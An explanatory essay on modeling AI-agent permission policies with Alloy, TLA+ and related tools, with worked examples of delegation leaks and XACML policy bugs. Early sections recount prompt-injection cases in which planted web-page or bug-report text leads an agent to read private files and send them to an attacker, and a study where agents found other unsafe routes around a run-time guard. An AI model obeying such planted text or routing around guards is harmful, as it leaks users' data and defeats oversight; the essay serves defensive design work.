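# Lightweight formal modeling of permission and tool-access policies for AI agents

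## Agent permissions and the case for checking them before deployment

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses which outside functions to call and reads what they return. These functions are the agent's tools, and each request to one, such as to read a file or send an email, is a tool call. A permission policy is the set of rules for which tool calls the agent may make, for whom, with which arguments and in what circumstances.

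Engineers use lightweight formal modeling to look for mistakes in a permission policy while it is still a design. An engineer writes a formal model, which is a short mathematical description of the tools, data and rules, and states a property that should hold, such as that no private file ever reaches an outside address. A program then searches the model for a counterexample, which is a sequence of allowed steps that breaks the property. Alloy and TLA+ are two languages that come with such search programs, and engineers were using both long before language models had access to email.

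### A leak through two servers

Snyk Labs' *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) describes this kind of mistake. Researchers at Snyk, a security company, connected an agent to two tool servers. One was Anthropic's official server for fetching web pages, and the other was a community project that converted web pages and local files into a plain text format. A user then asked the agent to fetch a page that an attacker controlled. Hidden text on the page told the agent to open a file on the machine and request a web address belonging to the attacker, with the file's contents attached. The agent did both. The demonstration used a system file, but the same attack could have sent private keys.

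Both servers worked as they should, except that the file server accepted any path, which Snyk Labs reported as a vulnerability and the project has since fixed. But Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* that this fix does not solve the larger problem. A file server with proper path checks still reads the files it is meant to read, and the fetching server still sends requests to the open web. Nobody is responsible for the rule that text from the web must not trigger a file read followed by an outbound request, because the fetching server controls only network access, the file server controls only conversion, and the application controls only which tools the agent can reach.

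### The agent loop and its permissions

An agent works in a loop. The host, the application the user sees, gives the language model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model either answers or produces a structured request to call one tool. The host carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input for the next round. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* that a result added to this input can influence everything the model does afterwards.

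In prompt injection, the language model treats text in a document or tool result as an instruction. The user's request and the planted page both reach the model as text, and the basic agent loop does nothing to keep the page from influencing the next call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) classes this as a way around authorization and a version of the "confused deputy" problem, in which an intermediary uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. For example, the author of a web page who has no right to read the user's files can get them read by an agent that does.

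Both servers in the Snyk Labs case used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents discover and call tools offered by servers. Connecting an agent to a new service usually required custom code before Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, but a user can now add a server with a few lines of configuration. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation, the protocol's steward, reports in *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) that MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level by August.

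An agent can be connected to a tool without being permitted to use it. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish three things that people often conflate. A permission covers one specific operation or kind of access. A grant gives the agent part of the user's authority for a task, under stated conditions. An approval is a person's explicit consent to a sensitive step. They also stress that permission at one boundary does not imply permission at the next, so an agent allowed to read a document may not be allowed to send it anywhere.

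Ordinary code outside the language model, called an enforcement point, should apply the policy by allowing or blocking each tool call. The model is poorly suited to this because the text it reads can persuade it to break the policy. MCP leaves enforcement to whoever builds the application. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification required hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but stated that the protocol itself could not enforce this requirement.

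### Calls that are harmless one at a time

A well-known weakness of asking the user about every call is that people stop reading the questions. Doshi and colleagues cite research on habituation and security fatigue. Even a user who reads every question carefully can miss harm that comes from a combination of calls, because each question concerns only one call. When the agent asks to open a file, the user cannot tell where the contents will go. When it later asks to contact a web address, the user has to remember which files it has opened and work out whether the request contains anything from them.

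Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference*, the documentation of a scanner for MCP servers, calls such a relation a toxic flow: tools that are harmless individually become harmful in combination. A toxic flow that leaks data needs a source of untrusted content, a source of private data and a public sink (a way to get information out). One tool can fill all three roles. A destructive toxic flow needs only untrusted content and a tool that does something irreversible, such as deleting files or sending money.

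Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* gives a cleaner example than the two-server case, because no tool in it has a bug. A development assistant reads bug reports from a code repository, looks up the relevant files and writes summaries. It also has a tool for sending web requests, to help with integration tests. An attacker files a bug report claiming that the fault can only be diagnosed by sending the configuration files to a certain address. Every tool has a legitimate purpose, so an access review that checks them one by one will pass them all. The scenario is hypothetical and Snyk sells security products, but actual demonstrations follow the same pattern. Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) describes how a researcher at Zenity Labs compromised the coding agent Cursor through its connection to Jira, a ticket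 tracker.

Reviewing tool combinations by hand is unrealistic. Invariant Labs (2025) observe that an agent may use any combination of its tools at run time, so an analysis has to consider every subset. Twenty tools have 1,048,576 subsets and allow 3.2 million different sequences of five calls, not counting the choice of arguments. The set of tools also changes with each server a user adds. The Model Context Protocol maintainers' blog (2026) accordingly treats risk as a property of the session rather than of any one server.

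The same post quotes a comment from a reader who proposes a blunt remedy, which is never to combine the three roles in one session that has touched untrusted content. A team that can work under that rule hardly needs Alloy, but many teams can't. The development assistant is useful because it reads outsiders' bug reports and private code together, and its owners will want exceptions for trusted recipients, approved messages, and data that someone has cleared for release. These exceptions interact, which makes it hard to tell whether the rules still prevent the leak.

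Permitted actions can also combine badly without an attacker. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent authorized to buy one item, which delegates the purchase to two other agents and allows each of them to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. Surapani and colleagues count limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

### What "lightweight" means

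Formal methods are techniques for describing software in mathematics precise enough for a machine to analyze. Traditionally, the aim was to prove a system correct, which was expensive. In the 1996 paper *Lightweight formal methods*, Jackson and Wing noted that proving things about a specification usually cost ten times as much as writing it, and that writing it was often already beyond a project's budget. They proposed describing only the parts of the system that carry the risk, after establishing exactly what the description is for and where it will fall short. The language should be simple enough for the analysis to run automatically, and the analysis should reliably find errors, even though it cannot prove there are none. In a slide from a 2017 keynote, *The Alloyed Joys of Software Engineering Research*, Jackson contrasts the traditional approach, which describes all of a system's behavior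 to show that it has no bugs, with the lightweight approach, which describes one critical aspect to find them.

The most important thing to model in an agent is the path from data through tools to the outside world. A formal model of the development assistant would keep the three tools, a few files, the marks that show which files are private, and the rules about who may receive what. It could leave out prompt wording, message formats and nearly everything about the language model.

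The term "lightweight formal methods" has since broadened to include techniques that run real code on generated inputs or inside a simulator, as in Brooker and Desai's account of Amazon's cloud business, *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*. The paper also provides some of the better evidence for the original idea. It reports that TLA+ let engineers remove subtle bugs early in development that testing would have missed. This is a company's account of its own practice, and the designs were for cloud services, not agent policies. There have been first attempts on agents. Doshi and colleagues checked a calendar agent in Alloy, and Zheng and colleagues' AgentThread framework checks agent protocols in TLA+.

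### Design checks, tests and run-time blocking

Testing runs the software on chosen cases. In red-teaming, people attack the running agent, often with planted text. Both methods observe the real system, including the language model, which no formal model does. But both cover only a sample of the system's possible behaviors. Jackson and Wing argue that how often tests miss bugs that are present is a worse problem than the well-known one that tests cannot show the absence of bugs.

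A red team may also record a pass for an agent only because its language model happened to ignore the planted page. The path from page to file to outside address is still open, so an attack with better wording, or against a different language model, could succeed. A design check tests whether this path exists, so its result does not depend on how persuasive the attacker was. It also takes less work than a test suite, according to Jackson (2019) in *Alloy*, because the engineer writes one property instead of many test cases.

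Blocking calls at run time is a separate and more mature practice. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found run-time monitoring ahead of other ways of enforcing safety, with guarantees that cover only single steps or short horizons. In one of those studies, blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correctly completed in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. These figures come from one benchmark and may not hold elsewhere, but they fit the concern about combinations of actions, since a guard that judges each action separately can be right almost every time and still fail to make the whole task safe.

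An engineer can use a design check, which blocks nothing itself, to determine what the enforcement point should block and whether the agent could still do its work with those blocks in place.

### Five premises

The argument for checking permissions this way is that a bounded search, which covers every case up to a chosen number of objects or steps, will expose the dangerous combination before the agent is deployed. This argument depends on five premises.

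1. The flaw follows from the permission design.
2. The flaw shows up in a small instance.
3. The formal model covers what the agent and an attacker can do.
4. Someone has stated the property and labelled the data.
5. The running system follows the checked design.

The premises matter most when the search finds no counterexample. An engineer can try the steps of a counterexample on the real agent, which tends to expose errors in the formal model. Without a counterexample, there are no steps to try, and the engineer can't tell from the result alone whether the design is safe or a premise is false.

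The first premise already excludes some serious failures. The same Snyk Labs article describes a server for running Amazon cloud commands that checked little more than how each command began, so an attacker could add a second command after a legitimate one. Because that bug is in the tool's code, searching a formal model that describes the tool as its documentation does will not find it.

The cases so far seem to have small counterexamples. The two-server leak takes one agent, one planted page, one private file and three tool calls, and the double purchase takes two delegates. Jackson calls the general claim that most bugs have small counterexamples the small scope hypothesis. The evidence for it is retrospective. Analysts ran Alloy at several sizes and then saw that a small one would have caught every bug they had discovered. This doesn't show how many bugs needed a size nobody tried.

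The cautious way to satisfy the third premise for the agent is to let the language model in the description make any call the policy permits at any time, because nobody can predict what planted text will make it do. The description should be equally broad about what an attacker can do. Zheng and colleagues assume an attacker who can plant instructions in web pages, tool results and messages from other agents, forge a tool's description of its own capabilities, and gain authority through chains of delegation. It is easy to leave something out. For example, Snyk lists the agent's own reply as a possible leak when the recipient is not trusted. If a formal model lets data leave only through email and web requests, it omits this leak, and a check based on it would wrongly pass the policy.

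The fourth premise is that checking depends on human work. A search program checks only the property it is given, and it cannot identify a private file unless the file carries a label recording how secret or trustworthy its data is. Doshi and colleagues found that existing approaches either require manual labeling or infer labels unreliably. MCP helps little, because its annotations are minimal and optional, and the specification advises against trusting those from untrusted servers.

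The last premise can fail even when the policy is perfect. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one person, and the policy records exactly that. The system then issues the agent a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service correctly validates the credential but has no information about the approved recipient or summary. Catching this requires a conformance check, which tests whether the running code behaves as the formal model specifies. Amazon built a conformance-checking tool called PObserve for designs written in P, another modeling language. According to Brooker and Desai, it checks logs from tests and production for behavior that the specification does not allow.

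## How Alloy and TLA+ search for counterexamples

Alloy is better at finding a bad arrangement, such as a set of grants and delegations that gives one agent too much power, while the TLA+ tools are better at finding a bad sequence of steps.

Agent A may read private files, and agent B may send messages outside the company. The designers split the work this way so that no agent can do both. But an agent can delegate to another agent, which can then use all of the first agent's tools. If A delegates to B, B can read a private file and send it out.

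### The example in Alloy

```
sig Tool {}
one sig ReadPrivate, SendOutside extends Tool {}

sig Agent {
  holds: set Tool,
  delegates: set Agent
}

fact SeparateGrants {
  no a: Agent | ReadPrivate + SendOutside in a.holds
}

pred canUseBoth [a: Agent] {
  ReadPrivate + SendOutside in (*delegates).a.holds
}

assert NobodyCanUseBoth {
  no a: Agent | canUseBoth[a]
}

check NobodyCanUseBoth for 3
run { some delegates } for 3
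```

A signature (`sig`) introduces a set of objects, here the tools and the agents. The two lines inside `Agent` are fields, and each field is a relation (a set of pairs). `holds` pairs agents with the tools they received directly, and `delegates` pairs agents with the agents they delegate to. A fact is a rule that Alloy treats as true, here that no agent receives both tools directly. A predicate (`pred`) is a named condition that has no effect until it is used, and an assertion is a claim to test.

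The predicate has to follow chains of delegation, because A might delegate to C, which delegates to B. The star in `*delegates` means any number of delegations in a row, including none (the reflexive transitive closure). `(*delegates).a.holds` contains every tool that `a` holds, plus every tool held by any agent that delegates to `a`, directly or through other agents. According to Jackson's *Alloy*, users of earlier checkers typically had to program this kind of search themselves.

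The last two lines start the searches. `check` looks for a case that obeys the facts but breaks the assertion, and `run` looks for one that obeys the facts and meets the condition in braces. Here `check` finds a counterexample with two agents and two tools: agent A holds the reading tool, agent B holds the sending tool, and A delegates to B. No smaller counterexample exists, because the fact stops a single agent from holding both tools.

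Alloy allows anything that the model's facts do not forbid, so an engineer who forgets a rule tends to get absurd counterexamples, which are easy to notice. When Jackson first checked a small model of web requests, Alloy produced a response that contained the request it was answering, and Jackson added a fact to exclude this. Every such fact is also an assumption about the real system, and a wrong assumption can hide a flaw.

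### Turning the question into a Boolean formula

The phrase `for 3` limits the search to at most three agents and three tools, a bound Alloy calls the scope. With three of each, `holds` and `delegates` each have nine possible pairs. Each pair is either present or absent, which gives 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations, few enough for a simple program to try them all. With five agents and five tools there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 1.1 quadrillion, and trying a billion per second would take 13 days. This is still a tiny design. Jackson calculates that five relations over five objects have about 10³⁷ possible states.

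Alloy does not try them one by one. It translates the question into a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem, which asks whether some setting of true-or-false variables makes a formula true. Each possible pair becomes one variable. With two agents and two tools there are eight variables, and B can use both tools if all four of these lines are true:

```
not (A holds read and A holds send)
not (B holds read and B holds send)
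B holds read, or (A holds read and A delegates to B)
B holds send, or (A holds send and A delegates to B)
```

The first two lines encode the fact, and the other two encode the negation of the assertion for agent B. Setting "A holds read", "B holds send" and "A delegates to B" to true, and everything else to false, satisfies all four lines. With a third agent, Alloy would add the indirect route through it to the last two lines. The scope limits the number of agents, so the list of routes is finite.

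*Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (Skandylas and Asplund, 2026) describes the general method, finite model finding, which fixes the number of objects, expands each logical statement over them, and passes the result to a SAT solver. Skandylas and Asplund use it to generate networks for security training, so each solution is a network layout that meets their requirements.

A SAT solver avoids checking every combination by working out what each choice implies. Once it sets "A holds read" to true, the first line forces "A holds send" to be false. With five agents and five tools, ruling out that pair eliminates a quarter of the 2⁵⁰ combinations. SAT problems can be intractable in the worst case, but Jackson reports that solvers efficiently handle most of those that come up in practice. Alloy also adds constraints to keep the solver from examining cases that differ only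 in names. For exactly two agents and two tools, 24 of the 256 combinations are counterexamples, and 12 of them are the other 12 with A and B swapped.

### Changing state in Alloy 6

The example so far is a snapshot with a fixed set of delegations. To study changes in Alloy 5, users had to model time themselves, which Practical Alloy's *About Alloy* calls often time-consuming and error-prone. Alloy 6 has time built in. The keyword `var` marks a signature or field that can change, and `delegates'`, with a prime mark, is the value of `delegates` in the next state. Words such as `always`, `eventually` and `once` express conditions over time, so an engineer can write almost literally that an email goes out only if the user has once approved it.

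A counterexample is now a trace, a sequence of states. According to the Alloy project's documentation, traces are infinite, and the tool represents each one as a finite sequence whose last state loops back to an earlier state. By default, Alloy searches traces of up to 10 steps. The setting `1.. steps` removes this limit but requires a separate checker, NuSMV or nuXmv. A fixed number of objects has only finitely many arrangements, so the unlimited search must eventually end, though it may run out of memory first. The documentation recommends the unlimited search for small descriptions, after the bounded search has stopped finding counterexamples. Both searches still limit the number of agents and tools.

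Alloy's *Time* explains that conditions apply only to the first state by default. The fact `SeparateGrants` would therefore restrict only the initial grants unless the engineer puts `always` before its condition.

### The example in TLA+

TLA+, which Leslie Lamport designed in the 1990s, describes a system as a machine that moves from state to state. A state gives a value to each variable. The engineer writes down the possible initial states and the actions, which are the kinds of step the machine can take.

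```
VARIABLES can, text, leaked

Init == /\ can = [A |-> {"read"}, B |-> {"send"}]
        /\ text = {}
        /\ leaked = FALSE

Delegate == /\ can' = [can EXCEPT !["B"] = @ \cup can["A"]]
            /\ UNCHANGED <<text, leaked>>

Read(x) == /\ "read" \in can[x]
           /\ text' = text \cup {x}
           /\ UNCHANGED <<can, leaked>>

Send(x) == /\ "send" \in can[x]
           /\ x \in text
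           /\ leaked' = TRUE
           /\ UNCHANGED <<can, text>>

Next == Delegate \/ \E x \in {"A", "B"} : Read(x) \/ Send(x)

NoLeak == leaked = FALSE
```

The variable `can` records which tools each agent can use, `text` is the set of agents that have read the private file, and `leaked` records whether an agent has sent the file out. The symbol `/\` means "and", and `\/` means "or". A prime mark on a variable refers to its value after the step, as in Alloy 6. The lines without primes are conditions for taking the step, so an agent can send the file only if it has the sending tool and has already read the file. `NoLeak` is an invariant, a condition that must hold in every reachable state. Many engineers find the notation off-putting, although language models now write it readily.

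TLC, the standard checker for TLA+, runs a breadth-first search from the initial states. It computes every state one step away, then every state two steps away, and so on. TLC stores a short numerical fingerprint of each state to detect states it has already visited. In the example, the first step is either A delegating to B or A reading the file. Taking both steps in either order leads to the same state, so TLC explores that state once.

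TLC finds no violation of `NoLeak` within two steps. At the third step it finds the leak and prints the trace: A delegates to B, B reads the file, B sends it. The file also leaks in a four-step trace where A also reads it unnecessarily. TLC checks all three-step states before any four-step ones, so it returns a shortest trace, or nearly the shortest when it runs on several processor cores. Every step in a shortest trace is needed for that leak, so blocking any one of them stops that particular attack.

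If the designers remove the `Delegate` action, TLC finds only two reachable states, one before A reads the file and one after. Every sequence of steps, however long, stays within those two states, so TLC has covered them all. But the result covers only two agents with these particular tools. TLC needs a finite set of states, so an engineer has to fix the number of agents and files and cap any counters, as Zheng and colleagues had to for agent protocols.

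The starting grants are harder for TLC. It would need 2⁵⁰ initial states to cover every arrangement of grants and delegations among five agents and five tools, whereas Alloy searches those arrangements with a SAT solver. But Jackson notes that Alloy analyses are usually limited to short traces, so TLC is better for checking long interleavings of calls by several agents.

Apalache, another checker for TLA+, is symbolic, meaning it writes a formula that describes many states at once. For a leak in three steps, the formula requires that the first state satisfies `Init`, each consecutive pair of states satisfies `Next`, and the last state breaks `NoLeak`. Apalache passes this formula to Z3, an SMT solver, which decides whether a formula about numbers and other data has a solution. A payment amount can then be any whole number, whereas TLC would have to try the amounts one at a time. But the engineer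 has to declare the type of each variable, and the search covers a limited number of steps, 10 by default.

Apalache can avoid the limit on steps if the engineer supplies an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that no single action can make false, so it stays true however long the system runs. `NoLeak` is too weak to serve as one because it does not exclude a state in which B has the file and is about to send it. For the version without delegation, the engineer would add that no agent can use both tools and that only agents with the reading tool have the file. An agent would then need both tools to leak anything, and no agent has both.

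### How small is small enough?

Suppose the designers keep delegation and add a rule to prevent the leak: an agent may not delegate to another if the two of them together hold both tools. In Alloy, `check` with a scope of 2 finds no counterexample. With a scope of 3, it finds one in which A and B both delegate to a third agent that holds no tools of its own. Neither delegation breaks the new rule, but the third agent can use both tools. The first result was correct for two agents, but it would have misled the designers into thinking the rule prevented the leak with any number of agents.

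If the small scope hypothesis is right that most bugs have small counterexamples, a slightly larger scope will usually prevent such surprises. The best experiments on the hypothesis use programs with planted faults. In *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, Marinov, Andoni and colleagues made 200 to 300 faulty versions of each of ten Java data structures through small edits, such as replacing `left` with `right`. They ran each version on every valid input up to a certain size. With maximum sizes between 4 and 7, the tests caught over 90% of the faulty versions for eight of the ten structures. For one of the other two, every uncaught version they inspected behaved exactly like the original, so no test could have caught it.

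Their comparison with random testing also favors small scopes. The researchers compared testing every input up to a given size with testing an equal number drawn at random from inputs up to one size larger. The random samples caught fewer faults in five structures and more in two. However, tests can execute all the code before the scope is large enough to catch every detectable fault. For a search tree, the first took inputs up to size five and the second took inputs up to size six.

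Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012), in *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, repeated the experiment on logic programs for 20 benchmark problems. Small scopes were again enough, but the detection rate often jumped suddenly. For a labyrinth puzzle, a scope of 7 caught 7% of the faulty programs and a scope of 8 caught 94%. For a knight's tour, the rate rose from zero to 77% in one step. Someone who increases the scope gradually and finds nothing new could therefore be just below such a jump.

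A larger scope also takes longer to search. *Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!* (2021) reports that the automatic tester WyQC did best at a medium scope on 23 of 31 benchmarks. This was partly because each test run had a 60-second limit and a timeout counted as a missed bug.

Oetsch and colleagues also proved that no general theorem can replace these experiments. A method that could always determine whether passing every test up to a given size means a program is correct could also determine whether two simple logic programs agree on all inputs. No algorithm can do that. The hypothesis is therefore a heuristic, and how well it works depends on the kind of system.

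None of these experiments concerned permission policies. The planted faults were coding mistakes, while a permission flaw is usually a rule that someone forgot. The closest evidence in Jackson's article is a study of five web security mechanisms in Alloy, in which a scope of 8 was enough for every bug found. I expect most missing rules about who may delegate to whom to show up at that size, but errors in policies that contain numbers may not. For example, a search that stops at 10 steps cannot find an error that appears only after the twentieth email.

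### When a bounded check is complete

For some designs, logic supplies a size that is certainly large enough. Momtahan, in *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy*, calls this a threshold scope: if there is no counterexample at the threshold, there is none at any size. ("Model" here is the logicians' word for a case that satisfies a formula.)

The reason is easiest to see when delegation is limited to one step, so that C can use A's tools if A delegates to C, but C cannot pass that access on. A counterexample then needs at most three agents: the one that can use both tools, one that gave it the reading tool, and one that gave it the sending tool. Deleting all the other agents from a thousand-agent counterexample leaves the flaw in place. It also breaks no rules, because the rules only forbid things, and removing agents cannot create something forbidden. So if there is no counterexample with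 three agents and two tools, the design is safe with a thousand agents.

Two kinds of rule undermine this argument. The first kind requires something to exist. If every agent must have another agent as a supervisor, deleting the supervisor breaks the rule, and keeping the supervisor means keeping its own supervisor too. *Toward a More Complete Alloy* (Nelson, Dougherty and colleagues, 2012) studies how separate types of object can help. If each agent must have a human owner, and owners need nothing further, three agents require at most three owners, so the size stays limited. The second kind uses transitive closure. Every link matters in a long chain of delegations, so deleting an agent in the middle can remove the flaw.

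Engineers can sometimes avoid the second problem by replacing the closure with a relation such as `reaches`. They require only that it contain every direct delegation and that A reaches C whenever A reaches B and B reaches C. These rules allow extra links that no real chain supports, so the check may raise false alarms, but a clean result at the threshold covers chains of every length.

Software can compute the threshold for suitable policies. *First-Order Models for Configuration Analysis* describes Margrave, a policy analysis tool, and shows that many common configurations qualify. In an example from Racket's *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis*, a user asks when a conference's rules permit someone to act on a paper, and Margrave calculates that three objects are enough.

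Without a threshold, a clean result means only that no counterexample exists within the bound. In *Typed Flexible-Arity Slotted E-Graphs*, Wu and Sullivan (2026) used Alloy to search for disagreement between two predicates, found none, and described this as "evidence within those bounds". A useful report of a check therefore gives the bound with the result.

### SMT solvers and proof assistants

SMT solvers suit rules about data, such as requiring that payments total less than $500 or that a recipient's address end in the company's domain. Alloy represents numbers as sequences of bits, which Jackson says makes it unsuitable for heavily numeric problems. When an SMT solver finds that a formula has no solution, the result covers every number and string the formula allows, provided the solver has no bug. But with statements about all agents, or about chains of any length, the solver may run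 indefinitely or return "unknown".

Some solvers handle statements about all objects by searching for small cases themselves, so the user does not have to choose a scope. *Constraint Solving for Finite Model Finding in SMT Solvers* (2017) describes a procedure that builds a candidate case from some consequences of the formula and checks the whole formula against it. If the check fails, the procedure looks for another candidate, adding objects if necessary. *Bounded Structural Model Finding with Symbolic Data Constraints* (Boronat, 2026) instead describes a tool that enumerates arrangements of objects within a bound and leaves their numerical attributes to an SMT solver. An engineer could check an agent policy this way, limiting the number of agents but not the payment amounts.

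A proof assistant such as Lean can provide a guarantee for systems of every size. The engineer states a theorem and supplies a proof, and a small, heavily scrutinized part of Lean checks each step. Suppose the designers divide the agents into two groups, give the reading tool only to the first group and the sending tool only to the second, and forbid delegation between groups. A chain of delegations that starts in one group can never leave it. Induction on the length of the chain proves this for any number of agents.

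Language models now write many proofs, which considerably reduces the effort that Jackson and Wing objected to in 1996. But when a proof attempt fails, the engineer still can't tell whether the theorem is false or the proof is just hard to find. In early design work the property is often false, so it makes sense to look for counterexamples first. Nitpick, a tool for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, does this with Alloy's search engine so that users don't waste time trying to prove something untrue.

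### Properties that hold because nothing happens

A policy that blocks every tool call never leaks a file, so it satisfies `NoLeak`, and a Lean proof of this would be valid and quite short. The result would be vacuous, meaning that the property holds only because the situation it covers never arises.

Vacuity is usually less obvious than this. Suppose the designers add two sensible-looking rules to the delegation example. Only one agent may hold each tool, and an agent may delegate only to agents that already hold all of its tools. `check` finds no counterexample at any scope. But these rules together mean that an agent with a tool can delegate to nobody except itself, so the company has lost the feature it wanted. The engineer can discover this by asking for an example of useful delegation:

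```
run { some disj a, b: Agent | b in a.delegates and some a.holds } for 3
```

Alloy finds no such case. The command `run { some delegates }` in the original description would have missed the problem, because an agent without tools can still delegate to anyone, even though doing so is pointless. A good `run` command therefore describes a task the agent is supposed to complete, such as sending an approved summary to a customer. In TLA+, the engineer can get the same information by giving TLC a claim that should be false, such as "no agent ever sends anything". If TLC finds no counterexample, the policy is too strict or the description has a mistake.

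A bound alone can also make a check pass vacuously. In the WyQC experiments, a tic-tac-toe program accepted only boards with nine squares, so the tester had no valid inputs until it reached arrays of size nine. Similarly, an agent policy might require two people other than the requester to approve each outgoing message. With a scope of 2, no message can be approved, so every assertion about approved messages passes. An engineer should therefore use `run` with the same scope as `check`. If `run` finds nothing, the rules may contradict each other or the scope may be too small. In this example, rerunning it with a scope of 3 would show that the scope was too small.

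## Checking written access-control policies

The simplest question about a permission policy is whether it can ever allow a request it should forbid. Answering it involves only a single request and a fixed set of rules, so an engineer can ignore delegation and the order of calls.

A request specifies who wants to do what to which object, and in what circumstances, such as the time. For an agent, each tool call is a request. A rule has a condition and an effect, either allow or deny. Rules with different effects can match the same request, so a policy also needs a combining method. Under "deny overrides", one matching deny rule blocks the request. Under "permit overrides", one matching allow rule allows it. Under "first applicable", the first matching rule in the file applies.

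Suppose an email agent has three rules:

1. Allow email to colleagues.
2. Allow email that the user has approved.
3. Deny email that carries a private file outside the company.

The user approves an email that would send a private file to a customer. The deny-overrides method blocks the email, while permit-overrides allows it. First-applicable also allows it, but would block it if rule 3 came first. Someone who picks the wrong method when merging two policies can therefore change what the agent may do without editing any rule.

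Deny overrides helps only if the deny rule matches. Suppose a programmer implements "outside the company" as "no recipient is a colleague". Rule 3 then doesn't match an email addressed to both a colleague and an attacker, so rule 1 allows it. The mistake is easy to miss in review because most people picture an email with one recipient, but a search program will also try emails with two.

### XACML policies in Alloy

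In *Automated Verification of Access Control Policies* (2004), Hughes and Bultan used Alloy to find a mistake of this kind. They worked with XACML, a standard language for access policies. An XACML policy gives one of four results: "permit", "deny", "not applicable" if it has no rule for the request, and "indeterminate" if something goes wrong.

The translator reduces a policy, however many smaller policies it combines, to three sets of requests: those it permits, those it denies and those that cause an error. Two policies can then be compared by comparing their sets. For example, a large policy still enforces every prohibition in a small one if its deny set contains the small policy's deny set. The same test can compare an old version of a policy with a new one.

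Hughes and Bultan's example combines two policies with permit overrides. The first lets people vote if they are at least 18 and have not voted yet. The second lets people look up the results. Hughes and Bultan checked whether the combination still stops everyone under 18 from voting, limiting the search to two requests and ten values for things like ages and actions. Alloy found a counterexample almost immediately, in which a 17-year-old who has already voted sends a single request to vote and see the results. XACML allows a request to name several actions, and the second policy permits this one. Permit overrides then permits the whole request, so the 17-year-old could vote any number of times.

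One repair is to require a single action per request. Another is to use a combining method that reports an error when both policies apply. Hughes and Bultan also tried showing the results only to people who had voted successfully, and Alloy then found no counterexample. A rule that checked only for a recorded vote, not a successful one, would still allow this request, because the 17-year-old's record shows a vote.

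How conclusive a check is depends on the data in the policy. If every field takes its value from a fixed list, the translation into Alloy is exact, and a check that finds no counterexample is conclusive. If a field can hold any number or text, such a check covers only the chosen scope, though any counterexample it finds is real. The hardest policies to check call functions that Alloy cannot compute, such as a pattern search inside a document. The translation lets these functions return any value, so a counterexample may be false, and the engineer has to check it against the original policy. Agent policies are likely to contain many conditions that need these functions, such as whether a message includes a password.

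To test the method on a larger policy, Hughes and Bultan compared a medical-records example from the XACML standard with a subset of itself. Confirming that the full policy includes the subset took 10 seconds with one value per field and 64 seconds with four. Showing that the subset does not include the full policy took 12 seconds with one value and 42 seconds with two. Beyond these sizes, the formula was too large for Alloy. They used a 1 GHz computer, so the times would be much shorter today, but they found that the time grew exponentially with the bound.

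### Amazon's policy language in Z and Alloy

In *On the modelling and analysis of Amazon Web Services access policies* (2009), Power, Slaymaker and Simpson studied the language that Amazon's cloud customers used to control access to message queues. They described it first in Z, a notation better suited than Alloy to formal proof, and then in Alloy. Earlier work on XACML had left out some of that language's harder features, but Amazon's language was simple enough to model in full.

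In Power and colleagues' first test, an application puts jobs in one queue and a cloud machine puts the results in another. Four rules let each side send and receive messages until a shared deadline. The researchers used Alloy to check whether anyone could send a job but not read the result. This happens if the application sends a job exactly at the deadline, because the result arrives too late to read. The policy blocks something it should allow, so a search for leaks alone would not have found the problem.

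The counterexample needs at least six values: true, false, an IP address, a text string and two times. Only the times matter to the flaw, but every request must have a value for each of four fields, so Alloy needs the other values too. With a scope of only five values, it would have found no counterexample. A counterexample that sounds small can therefore require a larger scope than an engineer would guess.

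Power and colleagues also used Alloy to write a policy that met three requirements: only the application may read from a certain queue, only the cloud machine may send to it, and nobody may delete messages or change settings. A single Alloy search cannot both find a policy and test it against every possible request, because it can return a policy together with only requests that the policy handles correctly. So they alternated between two searches. The first produced a policy that gave the right answers for four sample requests. The second looked for a request that the policy got wrong, which they added to the samples before repeating the first search. After six rounds they had a policy with two rules that passed all three checks up to a size of 20. They do not report how long this took.

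The method relies on a person to decide whether each new request should succeed. Power and colleagues list one request, in which the cloud machine tries to read from the queue, among those that should succeed, which contradicts their first requirement. This is probably a misprint, since the final policy correctly blocks the request, but a real mistake of this kind would lead the search to a wrong policy.

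### The official guidance

Hu, Kuhn and Yaga (2017) argue in *Verification and Test Methods for Access Control Policies/Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, that faulty policies compromise systems more often than broken cryptography does, though they give no figures. They define safety as requiring both that no permission leaks to anyone unauthorized and that authorized users can always get the access they should have. The voting bug violates the first requirement, and the queue deadline violates the second. The two other kinds of fault they list are rules that give conflicting answers and inheritance chains that loop back to their start.

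Hu and colleagues give an example that applies to the earlier delegation design. They state separation of duties, the principle that no one person should have enough power to misuse a system alone, as two requirements: neither of two conflicting parties may inherit the other's privileges, and nobody else may inherit from both. The delegation design included only the first, so two agents could still combine their tools by delegating to a third.

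Hu and colleagues check a policy by describing it as a state machine, writing the requirements in temporal logic (a notation for stating what must always or eventually be true), and running a model checker, a search program similar to TLC. NIST has since published a more detailed guide to this step.

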